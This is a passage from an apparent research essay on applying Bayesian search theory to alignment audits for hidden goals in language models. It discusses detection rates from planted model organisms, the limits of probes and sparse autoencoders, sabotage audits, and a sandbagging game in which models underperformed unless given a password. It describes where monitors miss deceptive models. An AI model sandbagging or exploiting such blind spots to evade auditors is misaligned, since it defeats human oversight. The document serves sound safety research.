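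Their method of building organisms does let them vary strength on its own. They multiply the weight changes from the quirk's training by a factor q between 0 and 1, where q = 0 gives the original model and q = 1 gives the full organism. In one organism with an age bias, the bias appeared at about the same rate when q fell from 1 to 0.8, and dropped below their minimum only at 0.6 or less. So the change inside a model can shrink by a fifth without visibly changing its behaviour. Running a detection test at each value of q would show how detection changes with q for one quirk and one training history. The study of small models lacked this experiment.

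### One curve for each training history

The probability of detection may well rise with behavioural strength, but the relationship depends on how the target was trained into the model. Training history affects detection here much as colour and surroundings affect how easily dummies are found in search experiments. A detection function for behavioural strength would also need to include training history, the base model, and whether the auditor has a reference version.

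The auditor can't fill in these values. To measure the expression rate of an unknown goal, they would have to know its trigger and recognise the behaviour, and by then they would have found the goal. The training history of an accidental goal is usually unknown too, even to a developer who has all the training data.

The effect on an audit can be large. Suppose an auditor starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a goal exists, and treats the average accuracies from the oracle experiments as the chance that one attempt finds the goal if it exists. The table shows the auditor's revised estimate after one attempt finds nothing.

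| Model organisms behind the detection rate | Detection rate | Estimate after an empty search |
|---|---|---|
| Directly trained | 41.1% | 37% |
| Students of directly trained organisms | 16.3% | 46% |
| Students, teacher trained on preference pairs | 5.6% | 49% |

The expression rates were similar for each quirk, so the auditor couldn't work out which row to use by measuring behaviour more carefully. A cautious auditor would report the detection rates for several training methods and base the conclusion on the lowest rate that could plausibly apply.

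### From planted to natural behaviours

Organisms are useful for estimating detection rates only if hidden goals in real models resemble planted quirks. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether interpretability tools help with behaviours that nobody planted.

An AI investigator searched models' responses for anything unexpected, then edited the prompts to find out what caused it. In one case, when asked to explain a program, Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 gave the wrong range for a random number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30.

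A second AI then saw the original conversation and a proposed edit, and had to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. For some conversations it could also consult one of three tools: an activation oracle, an SAE, or a natural-language autoencoder, which is a model trained to describe individual activations in words. None of the tools improved its predictions for either of the two models studied. The result was the same for predictors from three companies.

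Karvonen and colleagues think planted quirks are easier because they put something into the activations that the prompt doesn't explain. If a model is keeping a secret word, for example, an auditor can look for an active concept that the conversation doesn't mention. For a natural behaviour, the cause is often an ordinary part of the prompt. The tools usually picked up both the cause and the behaviour, but rarely the link between them. In cases where an edit changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the causal link only 0.6% of the time.

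This experiment is indirect evidence about hidden goals. The predictor had the conversation and only had to judge a proposed explanation, whereas an auditor has to think of the goal. A hidden goal might also resemble a planted quirk more than a coding error does, if it is active in unrelated conversations. The experiment doesn't show that the tools would miss such a goal.

It does show that a tool's success on planted quirks may not carry over to other goals. Szablewski and colleagues expect goals that arise earlier in training to be even harder to detect, because their traces would mix with everything else the model learns, though they haven't tested this. Detection rates from model organisms are therefore probably too high for goals that arise naturally. To measure the difference, researchers would need natural goals that had been confirmed by other means.

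## Whether detection rates can be attached to regions of a model

No variable so far gives an auditor both a distance to an unknown target and a known spread for that distance. One version of search theory needs neither, because planners divide the search area into cells and give each cell its own detection rate. If an auditor could treat groups of layers or components as cells, the auditor could assign a search a probability of detection without knowing how close any reading came to the target.

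### Search by cells

The standard account of this version is Lawrence Stone's book *The Theory of Optimal Search* (1975). Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014), in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, describe applying it to an airliner that disappeared over the Atlantic in 2009. Two years of searching had failed to find the wreck on the seabed, but in 2011 a search based on their probability map found it within about a week.

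The theory places the object in one of J cells. The searcher's estimate that it is in cell j is p(j), and a detection function b(j, z) gives the chance that an effort z, often measured in hours, finds the object if it is in cell j. The probability of detection for the whole search is then

P = Σ p(j)·b(j, z_j)

A common choice for the detection function is

b(j, z) = 1 − e^(−a_j·z)

This is Koopman's law for random search with a_j·z in place of coverage. The rate a_j can differ between cells because, for example, some parts of the seabed are rougher than others.

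If the search finds nothing, Bayes' rule gives a new estimate for each cell:

p′(j) = p(j)·(1 − b(j, z_j)) / (1 − P)

In *An Introduction to Search Theory*, Braga (1974) considers an object that is in cell 1 with probability 80% and in cell 2 with probability 20%. One look at the right cell finds it 60% of the time. After an unsuccessful look at cell 1, the probability that the object is there is still 62%, so the second look should go there too. Two looks at cell 1 find the object with probability 67%, compared with 60% for one look at each cell. With the exponential detection function, the next hour should go to the cell with the largest p(j)·a_j·e^(−a_j·z_j).

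The overall figure P averages the chance of detection over the searcher's beliefs about where the object is. The object is in only one place, so the true chance of detection can differ from P. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (Hong, 2026) separates the two. In one example, the object is equally likely to be in either of two cells, which have detection rates of 1 and 2. With a total effort of 2, the best plan puts 1.10 into the first cell and 0.90 into the second, and P is 75%. The true chance of detection is 67% if the object is in the first cell and 83% if it is in the second.

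Hong assumes that the searcher has derived the detection function from physical laws or estimated it reliably from repeated tests. No physical law gives the rate at which a probe finds goals in layer 20, so an auditor would need tests, each with a target known to be in the region being tested.

The theory also makes three assumptions about the cells:

- The target lies in exactly one cell.
- Effort in a cell can find only targets in that cell.
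- More effort in a cell gives a fresh chance of finding a target that earlier effort missed.

Rereading the same activations gives no new chance of detection, so an auditor has to measure effort by the number of new prompts. The other two assumptions are about the map, and neither fits a transformer well.

### Searching late layers for early goals

Suppose an auditor puts the chance of a hidden goal at 20%, split evenly between goals that early layers write into the residual stream and goals that late layers write. The third cell, no goal, gets the remaining 80%. The auditor searches only the late layers, with a method that finds late goals 70% of the time, and finds nothing.

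If searching the late layers can't find early goals, the full 10% for early goals remains, along with 3 percentage points of the 10% for late goals. The chance of an empty search was 80% + 10% + 3% = 93%, so the estimated probability that a goal exists falls to 13/93, or 14%.

But late layers carry much of what early layers wrote. If the search also finds half of the early goals, only 5 percentage points of the original probability remain for early goals, and the estimate falls to 8/88, or about 9%.

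| Share of early goals the late search finds | Probability of detection | A goal exists | Early goal | Late goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 14.0% | 10.8% | 3.2% |
| Half | 60% | 9.1% | 5.7% | 3.4% |
| 70% | 70% | 7.0% | 3.5% | 3.5% |

The auditor did the same work in every row. In the top row, a goal in the early layers is now more than three times as likely as one in the late layers, so the early layers are the obvious place to look next. In the bottom row, the search gives no reason to prefer either region.

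The theory can accommodate this if each rate has two labels. Let a_ij be the rate at which effort in region i finds targets that region j writes. A target from region j then escapes the whole search with probability

e^(−Σ a_ij·z_i)

where the sum runs over the regions that the auditor searched. Since early layers can't contain what later layers have yet to write, a_ij is zero whenever region i comes before region j. Two regions then need three rates instead of two, and a model with 60 layers needs 1,830 instead of 60. The layer scans described earlier supply some of these numbers for demographic words, which remained readable at every layer of two small models, but a word in the prompt may persist much better than a goal does.

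### One behaviour in several places

A target can also occupy more than one region, in two ways that affect detection very differently. First, the model might store a complete copy of the goal in each region. In the example above, the late search would then find the goal 70% of the time, wherever else it was, and the estimate would fall to 7%.

Alternatively, each region might carry only part of the signal. Suppose a target has a total separation of 4, spread evenly over 16 regions with independent noise. Squared separations add, so each region has a separation of 1. At a 1% false positive rate, a reading of one region detects 9% of active inputs. If the auditor tests all 16 regions separately, with a stricter threshold to keep the overall false positive rate at 1%, at least one test detects the target on 19% of active inputs. Adding the 16 readings into a single score would detect 95% at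 the same false positive rate. The detection rates of individual regions therefore don't show how well the auditor can detect the target by combining them.

Neural representations often appear to be entangled and distributed. Squires and Ravikumar (2026) start from this observation in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* and ask when activations are enough to determine the concepts behind them. In a simplified version of one of their examples, a site has activation u on half of all inputs and v on the other half. One explanation is that there are two equally common concepts, c and d, and that c always produces u and d always produces v. Another is that concept a is present on three quarters of inputs and produces u two thirds of the time and v otherwise, while concept b is present on the remaining quarter and always produces v. Both explanations predict the same activations,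 so more activation data can't show which is right. But under the first, v means that d is certainly present, while under the second, v means there is only a 50% chance that b is. An auditor would have to make further assumptions about how concepts produce activations to choose between them, and only then could say which region holds which concept.

Explanations of behaviour have the same problem. In small networks trained on toy tasks, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) finds that several circuits can reproduce one behaviour, and that one algorithm can match several sets of directions in the same network.

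Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, looked for alternative neuron circuits in three pre-trained language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The models answered two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and set them to the activations they had when the model was given only the first step, whose answer in this example is France. In 28 of 32 cases the model then preferred the intermediate answer to the final one, and 12 random neurons never had this effect. Yavuz also tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases, the group contained two subsets with no neuron in common, either of which was enough to change the preference. This was more common when the model was less sure of its answer, though Yavuz chose the cut-off for that comparison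 after seeing some of the results.

All these subsets come from one group of 12 neurons, and two subsets may well lie in the same layers. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against treating single neurons as cells, but it provides much less evidence about bands of layers.

Another of Yavuz's experiments shows that a region can matter to a behaviour without containing anything specific to it. Setting 12 neurons to zero lowered a model's preference for the correct capital by 27%. Replacing their activations with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing, because these neurons were nearly constant across questions. An auditor who read them would therefore have learned nothing about which capital the model favoured.

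### Do different circuits mean different locations?

Two experiments from 2026 seem to disagree about whether detection rates can be attached to regions of a model. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used a copying task in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. The model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and should continue with D. The researchers varied how common the tokens were in the training data and extracted 75 circuits from five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

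Searches on rare and common tokens found clearly different circuits, and so did repeated searches on tokens of similar frequency. The differences had little effect on performance. Connections found only with tokens from one frequency group also helped with tokens from the others, and in every model above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most frequency groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues conclude that the search picks one of many interchangeable circuits.

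They also checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers to follow either of two rules depending on a cue. In six of these transformers, they confirmed that the rules relied on different components, and the tests detected the difference in all six. This makes the result on copying fairly convincing, although it doesn't cover differences between token positions or between features inside a component.

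*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) kept the model (GPT-2 Small) and the task (indirect object identification) fixed and varied the analyst's settings, including the search objective, the way of removing components, the performance measure and the size threshold. Of 15,840 combinations taken from published work, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then identified the part of the network where most of each circuit lay. This was the early layers for 48% of the circuits, the late layers for 44% and the middle layers for 9%. Two randomly chosen combinations of settings gave different parts of the network 57% of the time.

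Much of this disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. Between circuits of the same size, the disagreement rate was 27%, against 38% for random circuits of matching size. So the searches locate something, but not reliably enough for an auditor to conclusively assign the behaviour to one region.

Mahale also found that different circuits agreed little more than chance on which prompts they got right, scoring 0.015 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This appears to contradict Makou and colleagues, who found interchangeable circuits. However, a third of Mahale's circuits had only 10 connections, and accuracy rose with size from 51% to 95%. Guessing between the two names would give 50%, so a circuit with 51% accuracy hardly performs the task, and its location is poor evidence about where the behaviour lies. Makou and colleagues compared circuits that performed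 their task and kept the search method fixed.

An auditor could use the shared core to draw regions by repeating a search many times and keeping the connections that most runs select, as Makou and colleagues recommend. These regions would be sets of connections, not whole components. When Makou and colleagues kept every outgoing connection of each selected component, measured accuracy rose by up to 85 percentage points. A region made of whole components can therefore seem to contain a behaviour that the selected connections can't produce alone.

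### Locating a fact and editing it

If a fact had one location in a model, the place where researchers find it should also be the best place to change it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers.

Each fact was located by causal tracing. Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding noise to the tokens for "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original activations in a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the probability returns. A large recovery means those layers carried information about the fact.

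They changed the facts with ROME, which writes a new fact into the feed-forward weights of one layer. They compared its success at nine layers with the tracing result for the same fact and layer. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to only 94.8%. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, edits worked slightly less well for facts with stronger tracing results there.

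ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time at every layer except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain. That can't be the whole reason, because Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods, measures of success, models and datasets. On an editing task they designed to match causal tracing closely, tracing did predict success to some extent, but the choice of layer remained a much better predictor.

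Tracing shows where information passes while the model processes a prompt, and editing shows where a change to the weights can override that information. A fact can therefore be readable at one location but editable at many. Because an auditor's tools read information from the model, the result is weaker evidence against a map of where a goal can be read than against a map of where the model stores it.

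Causal tracing is still useful in more recent work on unlearning, which tries to make a model forget chosen information. *ZeroUnlearn* (2026) averages tracing results over 1,000 prompts and finds the large effects concentrated in a few adjacent layers, across several models. Hase and colleagues traced many individual facts in GPT-J to layers outside the range usually edited. The two results are compatible because an average can have a clear peak even when many single facts lie elsewhere. *Where Identity Lives* (2026), which concerns models that process both images and text, combines causal tracing with tests on the weights and reports that the layers chosen this way are important for selectively forgetting one person.

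### What a regional rate could mean

Some evidence supports searching by region. Besides the work on facts, *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some capabilities depend on particular attention heads, and that removing those heads removes or alters the capability selectively. An auditor looking for such a capability could reasonably start with the attention heads.

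If researchers traced several hundred facts and recorded the layer where each had its largest effect, an auditor could use the distribution of those layers as a prior for where a new fact of the same kind would have its largest effect. Auditors can't build such a prior for hidden goals because no comparable collection of them exists.

ROME's success at almost every layer also suggests how to measure detection rates by region. A researcher could write the same false fact into one layer at a time, run an instrument at every layer, and record how often it detects the fact. This would directly estimate the rates a_ij for facts written by ROME, including how often an instrument at a late layer detects a fact written into an early one. For a hidden behaviour, the researcher could train only the weights in a chosen band of layers, but a behaviour confined to one band might be easier to find than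 one that ordinary training spreads across the network.

A more limited kind of detection rate doesn't require the target to have a location. Like a sweep width, it is specific to a combination of factors, in this case the instrument, the reading site and the type of target. For example, a probe at layer 20 might detect lies told to please a user on 70% of the inputs where they occur, at a 1% false positive rate. This doesn't imply that the model's tendency to lie is located at layer 20. Such rates can be measured with model organisms, but the rates for separate layers can't be used in the cell formula, because it would treat each layer as holding its own targets.

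In *Detecting decision-makers of an AI system in the feature maps under uncertainty*, Iwayemi and Suthaharan (2024) applied Bayesian search inside VGG16, an image classifier whose final convolutional layer has 512 channels, each with a 14 by 14 grid of values. From two bird images, they recorded which channels and grid positions supported or opposed the classifier's decision. They then added noise to the images and calculated posterior probabilities to find the matching channels again. They report that the method located these channels precisely.

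This shows that an analyst can use the parts of a network as cells when the target is already known. Iwayemi and Suthaharan took their prior from clean images, then looked for the same patterns under noise. An auditor has no clean version of a hidden goal to start from. The experiment also used only two images, and finding a known pattern again doesn't show how often the method would miss an unknown one.

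### Dividing the hypotheses

Since a detection rate depends on the type of target, an auditor can use types of target as the cells. Each cell is then a hypothesis about the goal, such as what it is, what triggers it and which stage of training produced it. For a search z, the probability of detection is

P = Σ p(h)·b(h, z)

Here p(h) is the chance that hypothesis h is true if a goal exists, and b(h, z) is the chance that the search finds a goal of that kind. The auditor can define the hypotheses so that exactly one is true, and one search can test several of them at once. The goal can be spread over the whole network, because the hypotheses aren't about where it is.

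Stone and colleagues began the search for the airliner in a similar way, with three scenarios. The first assumed that every point within 40 nautical miles of the last known position was equally likely, the second was based on nine earlier accidents, and the third was based on tracing floating bodies back along estimated winds and currents. They weighted the scenarios 35%, 35% and 30%, then combined them into a single map of the seabed. An auditor can skip making the combined map, because detection rates attach directly to the hypotheses.

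In the next example, a goal again has a 20% chance of existing. The auditor divides that 20% among goals with common triggers, goals with rare triggers, and goals unlike any that researchers have planted. The auditor can't use model organisms to measure a detection rate for the last group, so cautiously assumes it is zero.

| Hypothesis | Before the search | Detection rate | After an empty search |
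|---|---|---|---|
| Goal with a common trigger | 8% | 80% | 1.7% |
| Goal with a rare trigger | 6% | 20% | 5.2% |
| Goal of an unlisted kind | 6% | 0% | 6.5% |
| No goal | 80% | | 86.6% |

The estimated probability that a goal exists falls from 20% to 13%. The next search should concentrate on rare triggers, but even a perfect search for both listed kinds that found nothing would leave the estimate at 7%. To lower it further, the auditor needs either a reason to give unlisted goals less weight or a method that has found kinds of goal its designers had not anticipated.

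The search for the airliner also shows how averaging over an important hypothesis can mislead a search. Both flight recorders had beacons that should have emitted sound under water, but ships listened for 31 days and heard nothing. Stone and colleagues estimated that a beacon had an 80% chance of surviving a crash. To allow for broken beacons, they used a detection rate of 77% wherever the ships had passed close enough. This greatly lowered the estimated probability that the wreck was in those areas, but it was in one of them. A recovered beacon made no sound even when investigators connected it to a charged battery.

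Stone and colleagues later wrote that they should have kept a joint distribution over the wreck's position and the state of the beacons. In a simplified version, suppose the wreck has a 50% chance of being in the area the ships covered. There is an 80% chance that both beacons work and a 20% chance that both fail. If the wreck is in that area and the beacons work, the ships have a 90% chance of detecting them.

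| | Beacons work | Beacons failed |
|---|---|---|
| Wreck in the covered area | 6% | 16% |
| Wreck elsewhere | 63% | 16% |

After the ships hear nothing, the covered area still has a 22% chance of containing the wreck. If the wreck is there, the beacons have probably failed, so the sensible next step in that area is sonar, which doesn't need a working beacon. An auditor whose probe finds nothing can reason the same way about goals that the model represents in a form the probe can't read. If such a goal remains likely, the auditor should use a different kind of instrument instead of moving the probe to another layer.

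An auditor has to assign probabilities to the hypotheses, and the result of weighting them equally depends on how finely they are divided. With only the two listed kinds of goal, equal weights give a probability of detection of 50%. If the auditor divides rare triggers into dates, passwords and topics, and weights all four hypotheses equally, it falls to 35%. Regions of a model have the same problem, because an even split over layers gives a different prior from an even split over heads or neurons. But evidence about a model's history can justify unequal weights for hypotheses. A developer who knows that a model never trained on another model's responses can rule out a goal acquired through distillation, but that record provides little evidence about which layers would hold a goal acquired in some other way.

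## Computing and reporting coverage

To search by hypothesis, an auditor needs a weight and a detection rate for each kind of target. The auditor can set the weights by judgement but has to measure the rates in tests on known targets, which many audits lack. An auditor without measured rates may be tempted to substitute some other percentage, perhaps one labelled "coverage".

### Percentages that go by the name of coverage

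Under random search, coverage C is the average number of times the searcher would detect the object if the search continued after the first detection. The probability of no detection is then e^(−C), so the probability of at least one is 1 − e^(−C), which is Koopman's formula. None of these four audit figures can replace C in the formula, because none is an average count of detections.

| Figure | What it measures | What it leaves out |
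|---|---|---|
| Share of layers read | Where the instrument looked | How often it detects a target there |
| Variance reconstructed | How closely a sparse autoencoder (SAE) reproduces activations | Whether the target is in the remainder |
| Share of features labelled | How much of the dictionary has explanations | Concepts with no feature, and wrong explanations |
| Share of target types tested | How much of a list the auditor tried | How often the search found each type |

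The share of layers read can't exceed 1, so using it as the coverage in 1 − e^(−coverage) gives a detection probability of at most 63%. An auditor who read every layer would report 63% whether the instrument was perfect or broken.

Small shares can be just as misleading. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their auditing agent an SAE tool that read one of the 80 layers in Llama 3.3 70B, which the formula counts as 1.2%. Yet the tool helped the agent identify one organism's opposition to AI regulation in half of its audits.

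The fraction of variance that an SAE reconstructs is almost no evidence of whether it captures rare targets. Suppose activations vary equally in 100 dimensions, with variance 1 in each. A target active on 1 input in 10,000 that moves the activations by 8 units adds only 0.006% to the total variance. An SAE could reconstruct 99.99% of the variance and still miss the target entirely.

The share of features labelled uses the dictionary's features as its denominator, when it should use the model's concepts. In the earlier example with a billion concepts, the largest Claude dictionary had features for 0.06% of them. Labelling all its features would raise the share labelled to 100%, but the dictionary would still cover 0.06% of the concepts.

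The share of target types tested comes closest to being useful, because target types can serve as hypotheses. But Sheshadri and colleagues tested every tool on all 14 of their planted behaviours, and the tools' success rates still ranged from 22.3% to 58.0%.

### A detection function with several variables

A better figure starts from the number of detections. Suppose an auditor shortlists 100 SAE features with worrying explanations, runs N = 5,000 independent prompts, and raises an alarm if any shortlisted feature exceeds a threshold t on any prompt. The probability of detection depends on four variables from earlier sections: the concept's frequency, the active share α, the separation s, and the training route. The frequency sets the chance d that the dictionary has a feature for the concept, and the training route can change s.

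If the auditor always shortlists the right feature when the dictionary has one, the probability of detecting a target of this kind is

b = d·[1 − (1 − α·g)^N], with g = 1 − Φ(t − s)

Here g is the chance that an active prompt raises the alarm. The factor d is outside the brackets because more prompts can't supply a missing feature. The expression in brackets is the earlier formula for rarely active targets, with N·α·g as the coverage C. This substitution is valid because N·α·g is the average number of prompts on which the search detects a target that has a feature.

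The search makes 500,000 readings (100 features on 5,000 prompts). If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the threshold must be about 5.2 standard deviations to keep the false positive rate for the whole search at 5%. Real feature activations are mostly zero, not normally distributed, so an auditor should set the threshold by running the search on models known to lack the target.

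The next table applies the formula to three invented target types. The concept behind the common trigger occurs at 100 times the dictionary's threshold frequency, and the concepts behind the other two targets occur at three times the threshold. We assume that learning from another model's responses halves the separation.

| Target type | Has a feature (d) | Active share (α) | Separation (s) | Probability of detection (b) |
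|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common trigger, trained directly | 99% | 1 in 100 | 6 | 99% |
| Rare trigger, trained directly | 75% | 1 in 5,000 | 6 | 41% |
| Rare trigger, learned from another model | 75% | 1 in 5,000 | 3 | 1% |

Halving the separation reduces detection so much because the threshold is strict, and the chance that an active prompt exceeds it falls from 79% to 1.4%. For the rare trigger with full separation, doubling the number of prompts would raise the probability of detection from 41% to 58%, but no number of prompts could raise it above 75%.

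To get one figure for the whole search, the auditor declares a mix of targets, giving each type i a weight wᵢ, and averages as in a search by hypothesis:

P = Σ wᵢ·bᵢ

In the last column of the next table, the auditor initially puts the chance that a target exists at 20%.

| Mix (common / rare / learned from a model) | Probability of detection | Estimate after an empty search |
|---|---|---|
| 70% / 20% / 10% | 78% | 5% |
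| Equal thirds | 47% | 12% |
| 10% / 30% / 60% | 23% | 16% |

The search is identical in every row. On its own, the 78% mostly reflects the auditor's opinion about which targets are likely. Publishing the rate for each type as well lets readers with a different opinion recalculate the average.

Benchmarks also contain a mix, even when nobody declares one. Sheshadri and colleagues' most successful tool, a helper that has the model continue varied texts, scored 58.0% averaged over four equal groups of organisms. It succeeded 86.6% and 82.6% of the time in the two groups trained on documents, so its average in the two groups trained on conversations was about 31%. That lower figure is the better starting point for someone who thinks a real goal is more likely to come from examples of behaviour than from descriptions of it.

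Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each method on organisms built in many ways and not treating any single organism's result as meaningful by itself. They also recommend matching the quirk expression rate across the organisms being compared and, at a minimum, reporting it. Otherwise, a difference between two rows of a table like the one above could come from how strongly the organisms express the quirk rather than from the training route.

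### Repeating a search and combining tools

Rerunning a deterministic tool on the same prompts gives the same output, so it doesn't raise the probability of detection. For example, Sheshadri and colleagues' SAE tool always returned features from the same 50 prompts, so when the agent succeeded in one audit of an organism and failed in another, it had seen the same SAE evidence both times.

The activation oracle generated five answers at each token position, with some randomness in the wording. This repetition can make up for one bad description of an activation, but not for a target that was inactive on all 50 prompts.

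A different tool can add something, depending on which targets it misses. Let m₁ and m₂ be two tools' chances of missing a given target. If the tools err independently on any one target, the chance that both miss, averaged over all targets, is

average(m₁)·average(m₂) + cov(m₁, m₂)

The covariance is positive when the targets that are hard for one tool are also hard for the other. This is why two readings of a mix of strong and weak targets reached only 59% in the earlier example, instead of 75%. Two different tools can have opposite strengths, as in the last row of the table. Throughout the table, half of the targets are easy for the first tool and half are hard, and each tool alone finds 50% of all targets.

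| How the tools differ by target | Both miss | Probability of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Each finds 50% of both kinds | 25% | 75% |
| Both find 90% of easy targets and 10% of hard ones | 41% | 59% |
| One finds 90% of easy and 10% of hard, the other the reverse | 9% | 91% |

A second tool therefore adds 9, 25 or 41 percentage points of coverage, and the auditor can't tell which from the two tools' average success rates. To find out, the auditor has to run both tools on the same test models and count the models that both miss.

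Published results give only part of this count for interpretability tools. On Sheshadri and colleagues' organism that opposed AI regulation, the SAE and the activation oracle both helped, so their successes overlapped. No activation tool helped the agent find another behaviour, giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, but a text tool that has the model write users' messages led to success in 15 of 16 audits of one organism and 14 of 16 of another. For this behaviour, an auditor would have gained much more from adding the text tool than from combining several activation tools.

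Even text methods can miss different behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues also gave the agent summaries from Petri, a program that holds many test conversations with a model. With the summaries, the agent caught excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 without them, but it caught concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64, compared with 60. Its total for the two behaviours was about the same with the summaries (78 of 128 audits) as without them (77 of 128).

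*Pando* (2026), the benchmark that includes the organisms with secret car-buying rules, gives a reason to expect that activation tools will miss the same things. When models gave no explanation of their decisions or a false one, gradient-based methods improved predictions of their behaviour by 3 to 5 percentage points. Methods based on SAEs, circuit tracing and reading out representations all gave limited benefit. These averages suggest a common weakness, but they don't show whether the tools failed on the same models.

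*Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026), a computer security study, shows how to report overlap properly. It uses 194 known cases to test tools that look for passwords and keys exposed in web applications, and it lists how many cases each combination of tools found. Only one tool found 16 of them, only the same two tools found another 79, and no tool found 27 (13.9%). Manual analysis found those 27. The true number that every tool missed is at least 27, because the 194 cases don't include anything that manual analysis also missed. Planted targets avoid this problem because the researchers know about every one.

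### How many test models a detection rate needs

A detection rate from a handful of test models can be far too high by luck. If a method's true detection rate is p, it finds all of n test targets with probability pⁿ. The lowest rate that a perfect score supports at 95% confidence is the p for which this probability is 5%:

p = 0.05^(1/n)

| Targets found | Rate supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
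| 3 of 3 | 37% |
| 7 of 7 | 65% |
| 10 of 10 | 74% |
| 29 of 29 | 90% |
| 45 of 46 | 90% |

One miss raises the number of test models needed for a 90% rate from 29 to 46. An auditor who wants to claim 90% for each of three target types needs at least 87 test models and no misses.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to hide it, and added two harmless versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations with each model. A human auditor then judged all five models correctly within a two-hour limit.

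Three detections out of three are compatible with a detection rate as low as 37%, and no false alarms on two harmless models are compatible with a false positive rate as high as 78%. The researchers conclude that the audit would detect a current Claude model that was overtly trying to sabotage Anthropic. The conversations they found make this plausible, since some models stated their intention outright, but the score alone is weak support. Without the human, the agent's report and average scores identified only one of the three models, because averaging over thousands of conversations hid the few incriminating ones.

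An imperfect score supports an even lower minimum detection rate. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that found 7 of 10 behaviours planted in test models, which supports a detection rate of at least 39% at one-sided 95% confidence.

The choice of test models can matter as much as their number. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports success on all 7 organisms in its main test. The researchers started with 13 from Sheshadri and colleagues' collection and kept those that passed a preregistered check, which required an organism to show its behaviour on more than half of the triggering prompts and clearly more often than the original model. This is a fair way to test whether a method can work, but the 65% coverage that the result supports applies only to behaviours strong enough to pass the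 check. There is no rate for the other six organisms.

Repeated audits of one organism also don't count as separate targets. If an agent succeeds in 16 of 16 audits of one organism, this supports a success rate of at least 83% for that organism but provides very little evidence about any other. Another problem is testing a tool on the same models used to tune it. The organism opposed to AI regulation, one of the SAE's clearest successes, was among 12 that Sheshadri and colleagues had used to develop their tools.

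### The sandbagging audit

In December 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic published a much harder test in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025). The test shows both correlated misses and the limits of small samples. The researchers split into two teams. The red team prepared five models, some of which sandbagged on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The blue team had to identify these models without knowing the password.

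In the main game, two of the five models, Cedar and Oak, sandbagged and the other three were harmless. The red team had also given some models distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. In the first phase, the blue team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using deception probes. It judged only one model correctly, catching Oak but missing Cedar and suspecting all three harmless models. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It caught Cedar but missed Oak, and judged two of the five models correctly.

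Cedar's deception-probe scores were clearly raised on many tests, but the team didn't trust the probes enough to act on the scores. Oak's scores were no higher when it was sandbagging than when the password stopped it from doing so. After the game, the researchers trained a second kind of probe on examples of a model told to sandbag. These probes also responded to Cedar on several tests and missed Oak. An auditor who counted the two kinds of probe as independent searches would have overestimated the probability of detection.

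Fine-tuning might have broken the pattern. The researchers trained each model on a single correct answer from a test and measured how much its score on that test rose. Oak's score rose by 35 percentage points on a set of hacking exercises, the one test where it sandbagged. The blue team had run out of time to try this during the game. But the method also raised a harmless model's score on a science test by 10 points, and the team wrongly continued to suspect that model.

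SAEs carried a similar risk of false alarms. On the capability tests, the most active feature in the original Llama model had an explanation about refusing unethical requests, although the model did not refuse anything. An auditor could easily have mistaken this for a sign of sandbagging.

In the main game, the probes responded to one of the two sandbagging models, which gives a detection rate of 50% with a 95% confidence interval from 1% to 99%. Taylor and colleagues don't report this rate. They write that ten models, including five from an easier trial game, and a single blue team are too few to estimate quantitative detection metrics. The blue team also couldn't repeat the audit once it knew the answers. Taylor and colleagues value such games for exposing ways that methods fail, and the shared miss on Oak is a good example.

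In general, a target that can adapt to the search invalidates a detection rate measured on passive targets.

### Reporting a search that found nothing

Suppose an auditor has searched a chat model for hidden goals with a set of probes and an SAE, and has found nothing. Before the audit, the auditor ran the same search on 90 test models with planted goals. The results, all invented, were:

| Target type | Probes found | SAE found | At least one found | Rate supported at 95% confidence |
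|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common trigger | 27 of 30 | 24 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 85% |
| Rare trigger | 9 of 30 | 7 of 30 | 12 of 30 | 25% |
| Learned from another model | 2 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 3 of 30 | 3% |

Both tools missed the same 46 of the 90 models. If their misses had been independent across the whole set, they would both have missed about 34. If the misses had been independent within each type, that number would have been about 44, so most of the correlation comes from differences between types. By keeping the types separate, the auditor avoids most of the error from assuming independence.

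The report on the audit should then state the following.

| What to state | Entry for this audit |
|---|---|
| Instruments and sites | Probes at layers 20, 40 and 60, and an SAE at layer 40 |
| Inputs | 5,000 prompts on 400 subjects, written without knowledge of the planted triggers |
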